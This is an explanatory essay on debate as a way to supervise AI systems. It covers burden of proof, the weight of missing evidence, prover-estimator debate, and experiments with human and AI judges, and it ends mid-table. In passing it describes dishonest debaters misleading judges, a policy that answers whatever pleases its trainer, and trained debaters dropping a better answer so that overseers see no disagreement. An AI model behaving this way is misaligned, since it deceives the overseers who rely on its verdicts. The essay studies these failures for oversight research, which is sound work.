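# Why adversarial argument favors claims backed by near-term checkable evidence

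## Debate, burden of proof and a worked choice between two research directions

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict as a training reward, hoping that honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones. People have long settled disagreements about research in a similar way. A scientist defends a proposal, a critic attacks it, and a panel or funder who knows less than either decides. When the proposal is speculative, the critic often has the easier job, since anyone can ask for results and the project may have none for years. Whether the judge should side with the critic depends on how likely the project was to have produced results by now if the idea is right.

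### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports ends up deciding one small fact about them. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

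Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters instead took turns revealing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had committed to in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

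The debaters could choose misleading pixels to reveal, but they could not misreport a pixel. A revealed pixel is checkable evidence, meaning a statement the judge can confirm or refute now or soon, like a quotation, a calculation or a test result. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs such evidence. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The payoff of a ten-year research program likewise cannot be checked on the day of the debate.

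Debate is worth using on a choice like that mostly because easier methods don't work there. Developers train models best where a program can check the answer, as with code or formal proofs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) takes a research project in the quantitative social sciences as its example of harder work, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes research taste as judgment about directions whose advantage appears only in the later work. A developer can't wait ten years to give a training reward, but a debate yields a verdict the same day. Demand for such verdicts may grow. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) picture a stage at which AI agents propose the research and humans act like a funding body, and they list steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgment errs systematically. In *An alignment safety case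 sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company using debate to train an assistant that helps its staff prioritize research directions.

So far this is a plan, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing protocols suit research judgments, because experts may still disagree about some parts of a hard question after it is split up.

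### Who loses if nobody proves anything

The burden of proof is the rule, stated or assumed, that settles which side loses if neither proves its case. In a criminal trial, the prosecution loses. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, reject the assumption, common in textbooks on reasoning, that every argument has such a rule. They think an uneven burden makes sense when more than truth is at stake, such as a defendant's rights or the safety of a handyman who wants to know whether a borrowed ladder will hold. When the aim is truth, they think both sides owe reasons, unless an uneven burden helps to bring out the truth. For example, tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because the taxpayers hold the records.

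Dare and Kingsbury use stomach ulcers as a cautionary example. In the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved, but the Australian Gastroenterology Society left Marshall's report off its annual program, one of eight rejections among 67 submissions. Marshall and Warren ran a controlled trial of antibiotics in 1988, and the US National Institutes of Health endorsed antibiotics as the default treatment in 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on a burden of proof that weighed too heavily on the new theory. They grant that the critics had a point, because acid-reducing drugs were safe and healed about 95% of patients within weeks, while the antibiotics had side effects. That is a decent reason to change prescriptions slowly, but a much weaker reason to keep a talk off a conference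 program.

A funder choosing between research directions wants the most value for the money, so by Dare and Kingsbury's test a heavier burden on one side is fair only if it gets the funder more value. People do not seem to assign the burden this way. In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), Bailenson and Rips had subjects read short disputes and choose which speaker had more left to prove. Making the first claim added to a speaker's burden, and ending on a challenge such as "What's your evidence?" sometimes reduced it. In *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof* (1997), Bailenson and Rips kept the claims the same but swapped which side spoke first. Subjects still put the heavier burden on the first speaker in 58% of the arguments, although other readers had rated the two speakers' claims about equally convincing on their own.

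Fifty-eight percent is a modest tilt. The disputes were six lines long, on topics like abortion and college life, and participants judged who had more to prove, not who should win. But the tilt goes against whoever opens with a proposal, and someone proposing research usually has to open that way.

### Two directions at equal cost

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two research directions, which cost the same. Direction S is speculative. It has a 5% chance of being sound, in which case it yields 100 units of value, and otherwise it yields nothing. Direction N is near-term work with an 80% chance of yielding 4 units.

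The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For S that is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and for N it is 0.80 × 4 = 3.2. S is therefore the better choice, even though N is sixteen times as likely to succeed. S would break even with N at a 3.2% chance of success, because 0.032 × 100 = 3.2.

A critic of S can truthfully tell the judge that S will fail nineteen times in twenty and that N will probably work, but these facts alone don't make N the better choice. To win on the merits, the critic has to argue that S's chance of success is below 3.2%, or that its payoff is below 64 rather than 100 if the chance stays at 5%. The critic has reason to doubt the 5%, which the example takes as given. Real proposers make up numbers like these and have every reason to inflate them, and nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 3% chance by reading a proposal. The example also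 leaves out option value, the extra worth of being able to learn something and then continue or stop.

### What missing results prove

Now the critic asks what S has produced so far, and the answer is nothing. How far should that move the judge?

The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

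Suppose S had a 10% chance of showing an early result if it is sound, and a 2% chance, through luck or error, if it isn't. The chance of seeing no early result is then 90% if S is sound and 98% if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 0.92 lowers the chance that S is sound from 5% to about 4.6%. The judge has learned almost nothing from the missing result, and S, now worth 4.6, is still worth more than the other direction.

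A lack of early results is strong evidence against near-term work. Suppose N has a 90% chance of showing an early result if it is sound and a 10% chance if it is unsound. The likelihood ratio for no early result is then 0.10/0.90, which divides the odds that N is sound by nine. The probability that N is sound would fall from 80% to about 31%, and N's value from 3.2 to 1.2. It is therefore fair to ask what N has produced so far, and having nothing to show badly weakens the case for it.

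| | Direction S | Direction N |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being sound | 5% | 80% |
| Expected value | 5 | 3.2 |
| Chance of an early result, if sound | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of an early result, if unsound | 2% | 10% |
| Overall chance of an early result | 2.4% | 74% |
| Chance of being sound after silence | 4.6% | 31% |
| Expected value after silence | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of being sound after an early result | 21% | 97% |
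| Expected value after an early result | 21 | 3.9 |

The judge makes a mistake by carrying the habit over from N to S. Dividing the odds of S by nine lowers them from 1:19 to 1:171, a probability of about 0.6%. Although nobody in the debate has said anything false, S now appears to be worth only 0.6, so the judge picks N.

Overall, N's advocate will have an early result to present about three times in four, and S's advocate about one time in forty. Typically, then, N has a result and S has none, but even in that case the right verdict is S, at 4.6 against 3.9 for N.

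A proposer still can't ask for patience indefinitely. If each further period of work gives S an independent chance of an early result on the same terms, six periods without one lower the probability that S is sound to about 3.1%, below the original break-even point. If a sound S had about a 39% or greater chance of producing an early result, instead of 10%, one period without a result would be enough to bring it below that point. So the judge needs to know how likely a sound version of the idea was to have produced a result by now.

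Logicians have an old name for the critic's inference. It is the argument from ignorance, in which nobody has shown a thing and therefore it is not so, and textbooks list it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, disagree. They hold that the form of the argument is legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak, because of what they are about. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the formula, using a test of whether a drug is toxic. The weight of a clean result depends on the prior probability of toxicity, on the test's sensitivity (how often it catches a toxic drug) and on its selectivity (how often it clears a safe one). In symbols, with prior h, sensitivity n and selectivity l, the chance that the drug is safe after a clean test is

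l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h].

With the numbers for S (h = 0.05, n = 0.10, l = 0.98), finding no early result raises the chance that S is unsound only from 95% to 95.4%. The weakness of the test is easier to see from an even chance, where an early result would raise the chance that S is sound from 50% to 83%, while no early result would lower it only to 48%. Hahn and colleagues show that, from an even start, a positive finding outweighs a negative one whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two sum to more than one. For S, selectivity (0.98) is far above sensitivity (0.10), but their sum (1.08) only narrowly meets the second condition. Hahn and colleagues also criticize the phrase "shifting the burden of proof", which in their view labels an argument as weak without explaining why. "Nobody has disproved ghosts" is a poor argument for ghosts because our tests would be bad at detecting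 them and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

People reason this way up to a point. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments for a negative conclusion scored slightly below arguments for a positive one (4.27 against 4.53), but the reliability of the source mattered far more (5.58 for reliable sources against 3.21 for unreliable ones). A further experiment, with 72 undergraduates, varied the kind of record the information was missing from. A train timetable that doesn't list a station is good evidence that the train won't stop there, because timetables are meant to be complete. Newspaper archives that don't mention a secret treaty are much weaker evidence that no such treaty exists. Both the ratings and the gap between positive and negative evidence differed across the records.

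This makes the careless judge in the example somewhat less realistic, since ordinary people do not treat all silences alike. But people already know what a timetable is for, while a judge of direction S lacks that kind of background knowledge and would have to get the 10% figure from the debaters, one of whom wants it low and the other high. A debater may be right that a sound version of their idea would have shown nothing yet, but someone defending a hopeless idea would say the same.

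Complaints that debate is unfair to long shots tend to run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Judges favor checkable evidence. To test this one compares verdicts on cases of equal merit that differ in what the judge can check.
2. The preference lowers the standing of long shots. This does not follow from the preference alone. A judge might prize early results, read the silence of S correctly, and still fund S at 4.6%.
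3. Honest debate does not correct the error. The advocate of S has a good reply, which is to explain why silence was likely either way, and a judge who accepts it will stop dividing by nine. The doubt is whether judges do accept it, given that they cannot check the 10% any more than they can check the 5%.

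## What the theory of debate says about claims nobody can check yet

The theory of debate has a standard way to deal with claims that a judge can't look up, such as the 10% chance that a sound S would have shown an early result. The debaters keep narrowing their dispute until one small statement remains, and the judge checks that statement. This works very well for arithmetic, but a dispute about a forecast may never narrow to a statement the judge can check.

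### How a debate narrows to one statement

Irving and colleagues explain the narrowing with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. The correct count is 82,025, but the proposer says 82,026. The judge can't count that far but can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. So the proposer has to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and the critic names it. The proposer splits that half in two, and the critic again names a wrong part. After twenty splits, the proposer has made a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests that number and rules for the critic. If the proposer had said 82,025 and given correct counts at every split, the critic would have had no error to name.

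The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and can trust it because a strong opponent chose which points to contest. The rules therefore penalize debaters who change their answer. In the vacation example, a debater who proposes Alaska, hears that Bali is better and switches to Hawaii loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

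The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge has to inspect, which they call debate query complexity. In their main construction, the proposer writes out every step of a computation and the critic points to one faulty step. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the output of that step and its two inputs. Pointing to one step among s takes log₂(s) bits, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a computation of a million steps. They prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to inspect grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

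That theorem is about exact yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on an input the judge can look up, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems the cases where the debaters are weaker, where they don't know how the judge works (as with a language model), and where the questions are about human values. Forecasts pose a more basic problem, because the input doesn't contain what happens in 2041, so the judge can't look it up.

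### A forecast has no last statement

In a debate over whether S will prove useful in fifteen years, the proposer says that a new measuring technique will work, that it will carry over to larger systems, and that other researchers will then find a use for it. The judge can check parts of this today, such as a calculation or a quotation from an earlier experiment. A sensible critic leaves those alone and attacks the step about larger systems, which nobody has built. The proposer splits that step into smaller ones, and the critic again picks one that depends on the future. Eventually one debater gives some small step a 60% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the judge has nothing to check either estimate against.

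Irving and colleagues noticed a closely related problem. Halving also lets a judge check a long simulation. The debaters disagree about the final state, then about the state halfway through, and finally about a single step. But if each step involves chance, a dishonest proposer can choose the random results so that every step looks plausible while the overall outcome is extremely improbable.

A story about how a research direction will pay off is much like a noisy simulation. Say the story for S has fifteen steps, one per year. If each step has an 85% chance of success if the earlier steps succeed, the whole story has an 8.7% chance, and S is worth far more than N's 3.2. At 75% per step, the chance falls to 1.3%, and S is worth less than half as much as N. To choose correctly, the judge would have to tell 75% from 85% on fifteen questions about events that haven't happened yet.

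The critic could answer with an equally plausible story in which S fails. Irving and colleagues suggest such replies, but they recognize that a dishonest critic can also use them against a reasonable story, and they leave the problem open.

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for saying that nobody knows, if the debater makes a good case that ignorance is justified. They add that debate becomes useless if the best play is always to argue that we can never know anything for certain. A funder has an extra difficulty, because the money has to go somewhere. If the funder chooses N when nobody knows whether S will work, the critic can win by establishing ignorance, which is easy to do for a fifteen-year forecast.

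Paul Christiano, who coauthored the 2018 proposal, later named the wider problem in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). He calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that produces checkable information would also produce it. For example, what Alice will say next and whether an argument is convincing are accessible, but what Alice is thinking and whether the argument is correct may not be. Year-ahead forecasts are a doubtful case. A developer can't check them during training, but a model that forecasts the next day well might also forecast the next year well, and Christiano doesn't know whether to count on that.

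Some of what an expert knows about research is probably inaccessible in this sense. Christiano gives the example of someone who feels that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. The person may only be able to defend the feeling by saying that such feelings, built up over a long time, have tended to be right. A researcher who thinks S is promising may be in the same position, and a debate that requires reasons in small steps will not bring out this knowledge. For reasons like these, Christiano doubts that debate alone can align AI systems as they grow more capable. Christiano also imagines a company that decides everything by quick tests of things it can easily measure. Its code deteriorates, it loses its customers' goodwill, and it makes no research progress. This hypothetical example is not evidence, but a funder who paid only for checkable results would resemble the company.

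### Debating the odds

The debaters can avoid part of the problem by arguing about how likely S is instead of whether it is true. "S has better than a 3.2% chance, given what we know today" is a claim about present evidence, so a well-informed judge could have a sensible opinion about it now. A newer form of debate handles probabilities directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol designed to deal with a different weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a critic knows that an argument has a flaw but can't point to it. Suppose a proposer falsely claims that some huge number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't. The proposer divides the possible divisors into ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding which one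 would require the critic to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

In prover-estimator debate, the proposer is called the prover and the critic is called the estimator. It goes like this:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's number for it is too high or too low.
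4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If the new numbers don't fit the old one, the prover gains in proportion to the gap, but only if the prover named its direction correctly.
5. In the last round the judge's own opinion takes the place of new estimates.

If the prover tries the divisor trick with 100 ranges, one of which hides a divisor, the estimator gives each range a 1% chance of being the bad one. The prover can't find the bad range either, so whichever range it picks, the estimator is probably off by only one percentage point. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator wins without having to find the flaw.

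An estimator can also put a little doubt on every part of a true argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee the honest prover a win only if the argument is stable. A breakdown into subclaims is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favorable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

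A plan, by contrast, might have fifteen steps that all have to succeed. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, the failures can add up to a 15% chance that the plan fails, so ρ is 15. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug and 1/50,625 for the plan. The guaranteed reward for honesty is about two hundred times smaller for the plan, and a training process could easily miss it.

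If the prover has only unstable arguments, the estimator wins even when the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because, they say, the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they regard rejection as the safe error. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the coauthors found a mistake in the main theorem, but the method still rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments. Rejection is the safe error when the prover has written software that might be broken, but it is less obviously safe for a funder, who loses 1.8 units of expected value by turning down S at 5% and taking N at 3.2.

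Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions will divide into exact ones, such as mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, and fuzzy ones with plenty of noisy evidence, which prover-estimator debate can handle. A fifteen-year research plan seems to fall between the two, because each step depends on earlier ones, as in a proof, but the steps are guesses. The last round of the debate also depends on the judge's opinion. If judges tend to underrate unfamiliar ideas, an estimator that underrates them too will score well.

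### One flaw among ten clues

The case for a long shot sometimes rests on separate clues, each of them weak, rather than on a chain of reasoning. A rule of the 2018 game can harm such a case. Irving and colleagues say that a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalizes debaters who leave a point unanswered. The 2018 game needs the one-flaw rule because without it the debaters couldn't reduce a large tree of arguments to a single line of argument.

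The one-flaw rule is obviously right for a mathematical proof, which is why a trained critic that finds one false step is so useful there. But suppose the judge starts by giving S a 2% chance of being sound, and the proposer offers ten independent clues, each 1.5 times as probable if S is sound as if it isn't. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the chance to 54%. The critic then completely discredits one clue. The other nine have a ratio of about 38, so the chance falls to 44%. A judge who applies the one-flaw rule throws out all ten clues, goes back to 2% and picks N. A judge who weighs the remaining clues would pick N only after the critic had discredited nine of the ten.

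This assumes that the clues are independent, and proposers tend to exaggerate their independence. If all ten come from one faulty data set, a single objection rightly defeats them all. A proposer may also have picked the ten best clues out of a hundred, in which case they were never worth 1.5 each. If the proposer knew that one clue was false, that is a reason to distrust the other nine. Irving and colleagues want the judge to punish misleading statements even when doing so leaves the original question unanswered. That makes sense when the verdict is a training reward, because the developer wants models to stop misleading people. But when the verdict decides where money goes, the same rule can lead the judge to disregard nine good clues because of one misleading one.

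Irving and colleagues write that the rule becomes subtle when an argument combines several sources of weak evidence. They propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the proposer has overstated it. In the example, the critic might show that one clue deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.2 rather than 1.5, which would lower the total from 58 to 46. They also suggest having one debater summarize all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent clues meet this condition because the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up. But they note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and they want experiments before anyone relies on such debates.

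### How much weight to give an argument nobody can check

Stated confidences still leave the judge to decide whether a clue deserves 1.5 or 1.2, often with no way to check. A simple model shows how much depends on this. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds. Let the judge count checked evidence in full and multiply unchecked evidence by a weight w between 0 and 1:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + checked evidence + w × unchecked evidence

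Each piece of evidence enters as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Suppose again that S starts with a 2% chance of success and neither side has checked evidence. The proposer makes an argument that would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if the judge could trust it, perhaps an explanation of why a sound S would have produced nothing so far. The payoffs are unchanged, so the judge should choose S if its chance of success is above 3.2%. The last column shows the reverse case, in which S starts at 5% and the critic makes an equally strong uncheckable argument against it.

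| Weight w | S starts at 2%, unchecked argument for it | S starts at 5%, unchecked argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8%, choose S | 1.7%, choose N |
| 0.5 | 3.4%, choose S | 2.9%, choose N |
| 0 | 2.0%, choose N | 5.0%, choose S |

In the middle column, the choice flips when w drops below about 0.44. But a low weight can also help the long shot by keeping the judge close to the starting opinion. In the last column, this protects S from a critic who claims without proof that projects of this kind always fail. The long shot is at a disadvantage when the judge starts with a low opinion of it, or when the judge discounts the proposer's unchecked claims but accepts the critic's.

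Another good reason for a low weight is that a dishonest debater can give the same explanation for a lack of results. Suppose that 90% of people defending sound directions can explain the lack of results persuasively, and 30% of people defending unsound ones can. The explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and w should be 1. If 52% of the people defending unsound directions can give it, the ratio is about 1.7, and w should be 0.5. If 90% of them can, the judge learns nothing from the explanation, and w should be 0.

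Training probably pushes debaters toward that last case, since learning the speech helps a model that is rewarded for persuading a judge. Christiano describes a policy that answers every question by working out which answer will make its trainer happiest. Such a policy has to be accurate when a developer can check its answers, but otherwise it only has to sound right. A judge facing debaters like that should keep w low, even though this means rejecting some directions that really do have a 5.8% chance and giving up about 2.6 units each time. Arguing more eloquently won't help the proposer, who needs evidence that someone with an unsound idea would struggle to produce, such as a record of forecasts that came true.

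### What silence proves, and against whom

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes a hypothetical furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less than another over its lifetime. A buyer might wonder which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

In 1981 Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed how far such suspicion can go. Suppose every seller can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, and buyers know this. If buyers assume silent sellers have goods of average quality, the silent seller with the best goods gains by proving their quality. The average among the rest then falls, so the next best seller does the same, and so on until only the seller with the worst goods stays silent. Economists call this unraveling. The argument applies to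 N, whose backers would nearly always have results if it worked, but not to S.

Full disclosure can come about even more simply with two opposed parties. Demougin and Fluet (2007) explain in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* that if both parties have all the evidence and can present it cheaply, every piece helps one of them, and that party will disclose it. This reasoning fails when a party may not have the evidence. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who sets the compensation one party owes another. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know, so unraveling doesn't work. Shin finds that the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule that depends on how well informed each side is.

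Suppose some fact is equally likely to favor S or N. If it favors S, the proposer has proof of it 80% of the time. If it favors N, the critic has proof 60% of the time. Each side presents any proof that helps it and hides any that hurts. When neither presents anything, the silence counts against the proposer, who is the better-informed side. Silence had a 20% chance if the fact favors S and a 40% chance if it favors N, so the judge should now put the probability that it favors S at one third.

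Demougin and Fluet reach a similar rule in a model of lawsuits. In their example, the evidence everyone can see is mixed, and further evidence may exist. If the defendant can obtain it 80% of the time and the plaintiff 60%, the defendant should lose when neither produces it. If the figures are swapped, the plaintiff should lose. A judge who can place the burden this way can learn a lot from a contest that looks inconclusive. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that, for this reason, a contest between two parties works better than an investigation by the arbitrator, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

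When the rule is applied to research, the judge should count it against the proposer if they say nothing about what they know best, such as what happened in the pilot study and which earlier attempts failed. The judge should not count the absence of evidence from 2041 against either side, because nobody has it. A critic who asks "Where are your results?" may be asking for either kind of evidence, and the judge has to work out which.

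Demougin and Fluet also show that a bad burden of proof can perpetuate itself. Suppose a court regularly finds against plaintiffs who bring only limited evidence, so such plaintiffs stop suing. If one sued anyway, the defendant would expect to win and wouldn't bother to answer. The court would learn nothing from the defendant's silence and would see no reason to change its practice. A funder could get stuck similarly. If it is known to ignore careful arguments for long shots, serious proposers stop preparing them, and the arguments it still receives deserve little weight.

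They suggest a more active judge, who announces during the case how the ruling will go unless someone brings further evidence. In a research debate, the judge might say that N is ahead and ask both sides what S should have produced by now if it were sound. Adding debaters is a less reliable remedy. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when presenting evidence is costly, having more people supply it can leave a decision-maker worse off, because each may reveal less when the others reveal more.

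### When honest debate picks the wrong direction

In an honest equilibrium, each debater does best by arguing honestly, given how the other argues and how the judge decides. The judge then rates a long shot fairly if the debaters can present what they know in a form that shifts the judge's estimate by the right amount. A case that rests on a track record can do this, and so can a case built from many separate clues if the judge discards only the clues that fail. A long shot that the judge already rates above the break-even point only has to survive the critic's unchecked objections.

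A direction has worse prospects in debate if it depends on a long chain of uncertain steps, or if its best support is an expert's feel for the subject. Both debaters may know that such a direction is the better choice and still be unable to show it.

The 2018 game makes this failure hard to see because both debaters may give the same answer. Suppose both know, based on the earlier uncheckable argument, that S has a 5.8% chance. If the judge gives that argument a weight above 0.44, the honest debater, who defends S, wins. If the weight is lower, the debater who defends N wins, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Both debaters then learn to answer N and have nothing left to argue about. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, developers can skip the debate and take the model's answer. A funder would then see a recommendation for N and no sign that either debater had thought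 S was better.

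## Debates over a hidden text: how much checkable quotations help the judge

The first successful experiments on debate with language used questions well suited to debate. The answer was in a text that both debaters had, and the judge could trust any passage they quoted from it. Judges do well under these conditions. They do much less well when the debaters have no text to quote, and a debate about a direction like S is closer to that case.

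### Quoting from a story the judge hasn't read

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debate experiments used hard questions from this set about science-fiction stories. Most readers got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, and all readers with unlimited time got them right. The judge sees the question and two answers but not the story. General knowledge hardly helps because the story is fiction.

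*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer unopposed. The consultant had twice the space per turn and defended the wrong answer about half the time.

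Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, even though they saw less evidence in the debates. Consultants quoted about 402 characters per round, while the two debaters together quoted 362. Consultancies also ran longer, so their judges saw 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible in a debate when an opponent who has the whole story fails to refute it. A consultant has no opponent and so has to rely on quotations, and a dishonest one can leave out the passages that matter. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

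Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

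In a smaller test, AI judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw both quotations and arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. The arguments mostly helped whichever side had the wrong answer, so judges in this setting are right to prefer quotations to arguments.

Preferring answers backed by quotations is sound here because the story usually contains a passage that supports the correct answer, and a debater with the full text can find it. If a debater doesn't produce such a passage, that is strong evidence against the answer. Missing early results are likewise strong evidence against N, but not against S.

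### Taking the text away

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, nobody had private information, so the debaters' only possible advantage was being stronger models than the judge.

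With a hidden article, debate beat consultancy and also beat the judge's unaided guess, except when the judge was the weakest model. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. Without an article, debate on the text questions still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Of the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters, one did somewhat better with a debate and the other showed no significant difference. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with a debate.

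Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who believes everything the consultant writes will score 50% if the consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, with or without an opponent. With an opponent, judges were far more likely to catch a wrong choice but also somewhat more likely to reject a correct one. On the text questions without an article, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, and the two effects roughly canceled out for the strongest judge. Weaker judges were more accurate with no opponent.

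A critic helps most, then, when the proposer is usually wrong, as someone proposing long shots is. But a funder shouldn't count every mistake equally, as accuracy does. A funder who rejects S when it is sound loses about 97 units, the 100 it would have yielded minus the 3.2 expected from N, while one who accepts S when it is unsound loses only the 3.2.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no private text to quote, debated scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and the 3D printing of organs. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. The study had 507 judges in five conditions. In the main debate condition,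 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the debates' effect. The judges began well below 50%, so guessing again at random would have moved their score toward 50%. A different group answered a related question after reading a debate and scored 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing. Two more groups improved after reading a debate, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. All the changes were increases, so debate probably did help these judges, but they still scored far below the 84% and 88% of the QuALITY experiments.

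The weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When not told to hold any particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think that most of the facts were already in the models' training data, so the judges had little to learn from a debate and could be persuaded to abandon what they knew. These results are a bad sign for any plan to use such verdicts as a training reward.

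Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a case in between, in which debaters cited reference sources while arguing over claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultants could also cite sources, but accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer about half of the time. As in the story experiments, evidence from one side did little to protect the judge when no opponent could answer it.

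| Experiment | What the debaters could cite | Judge before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
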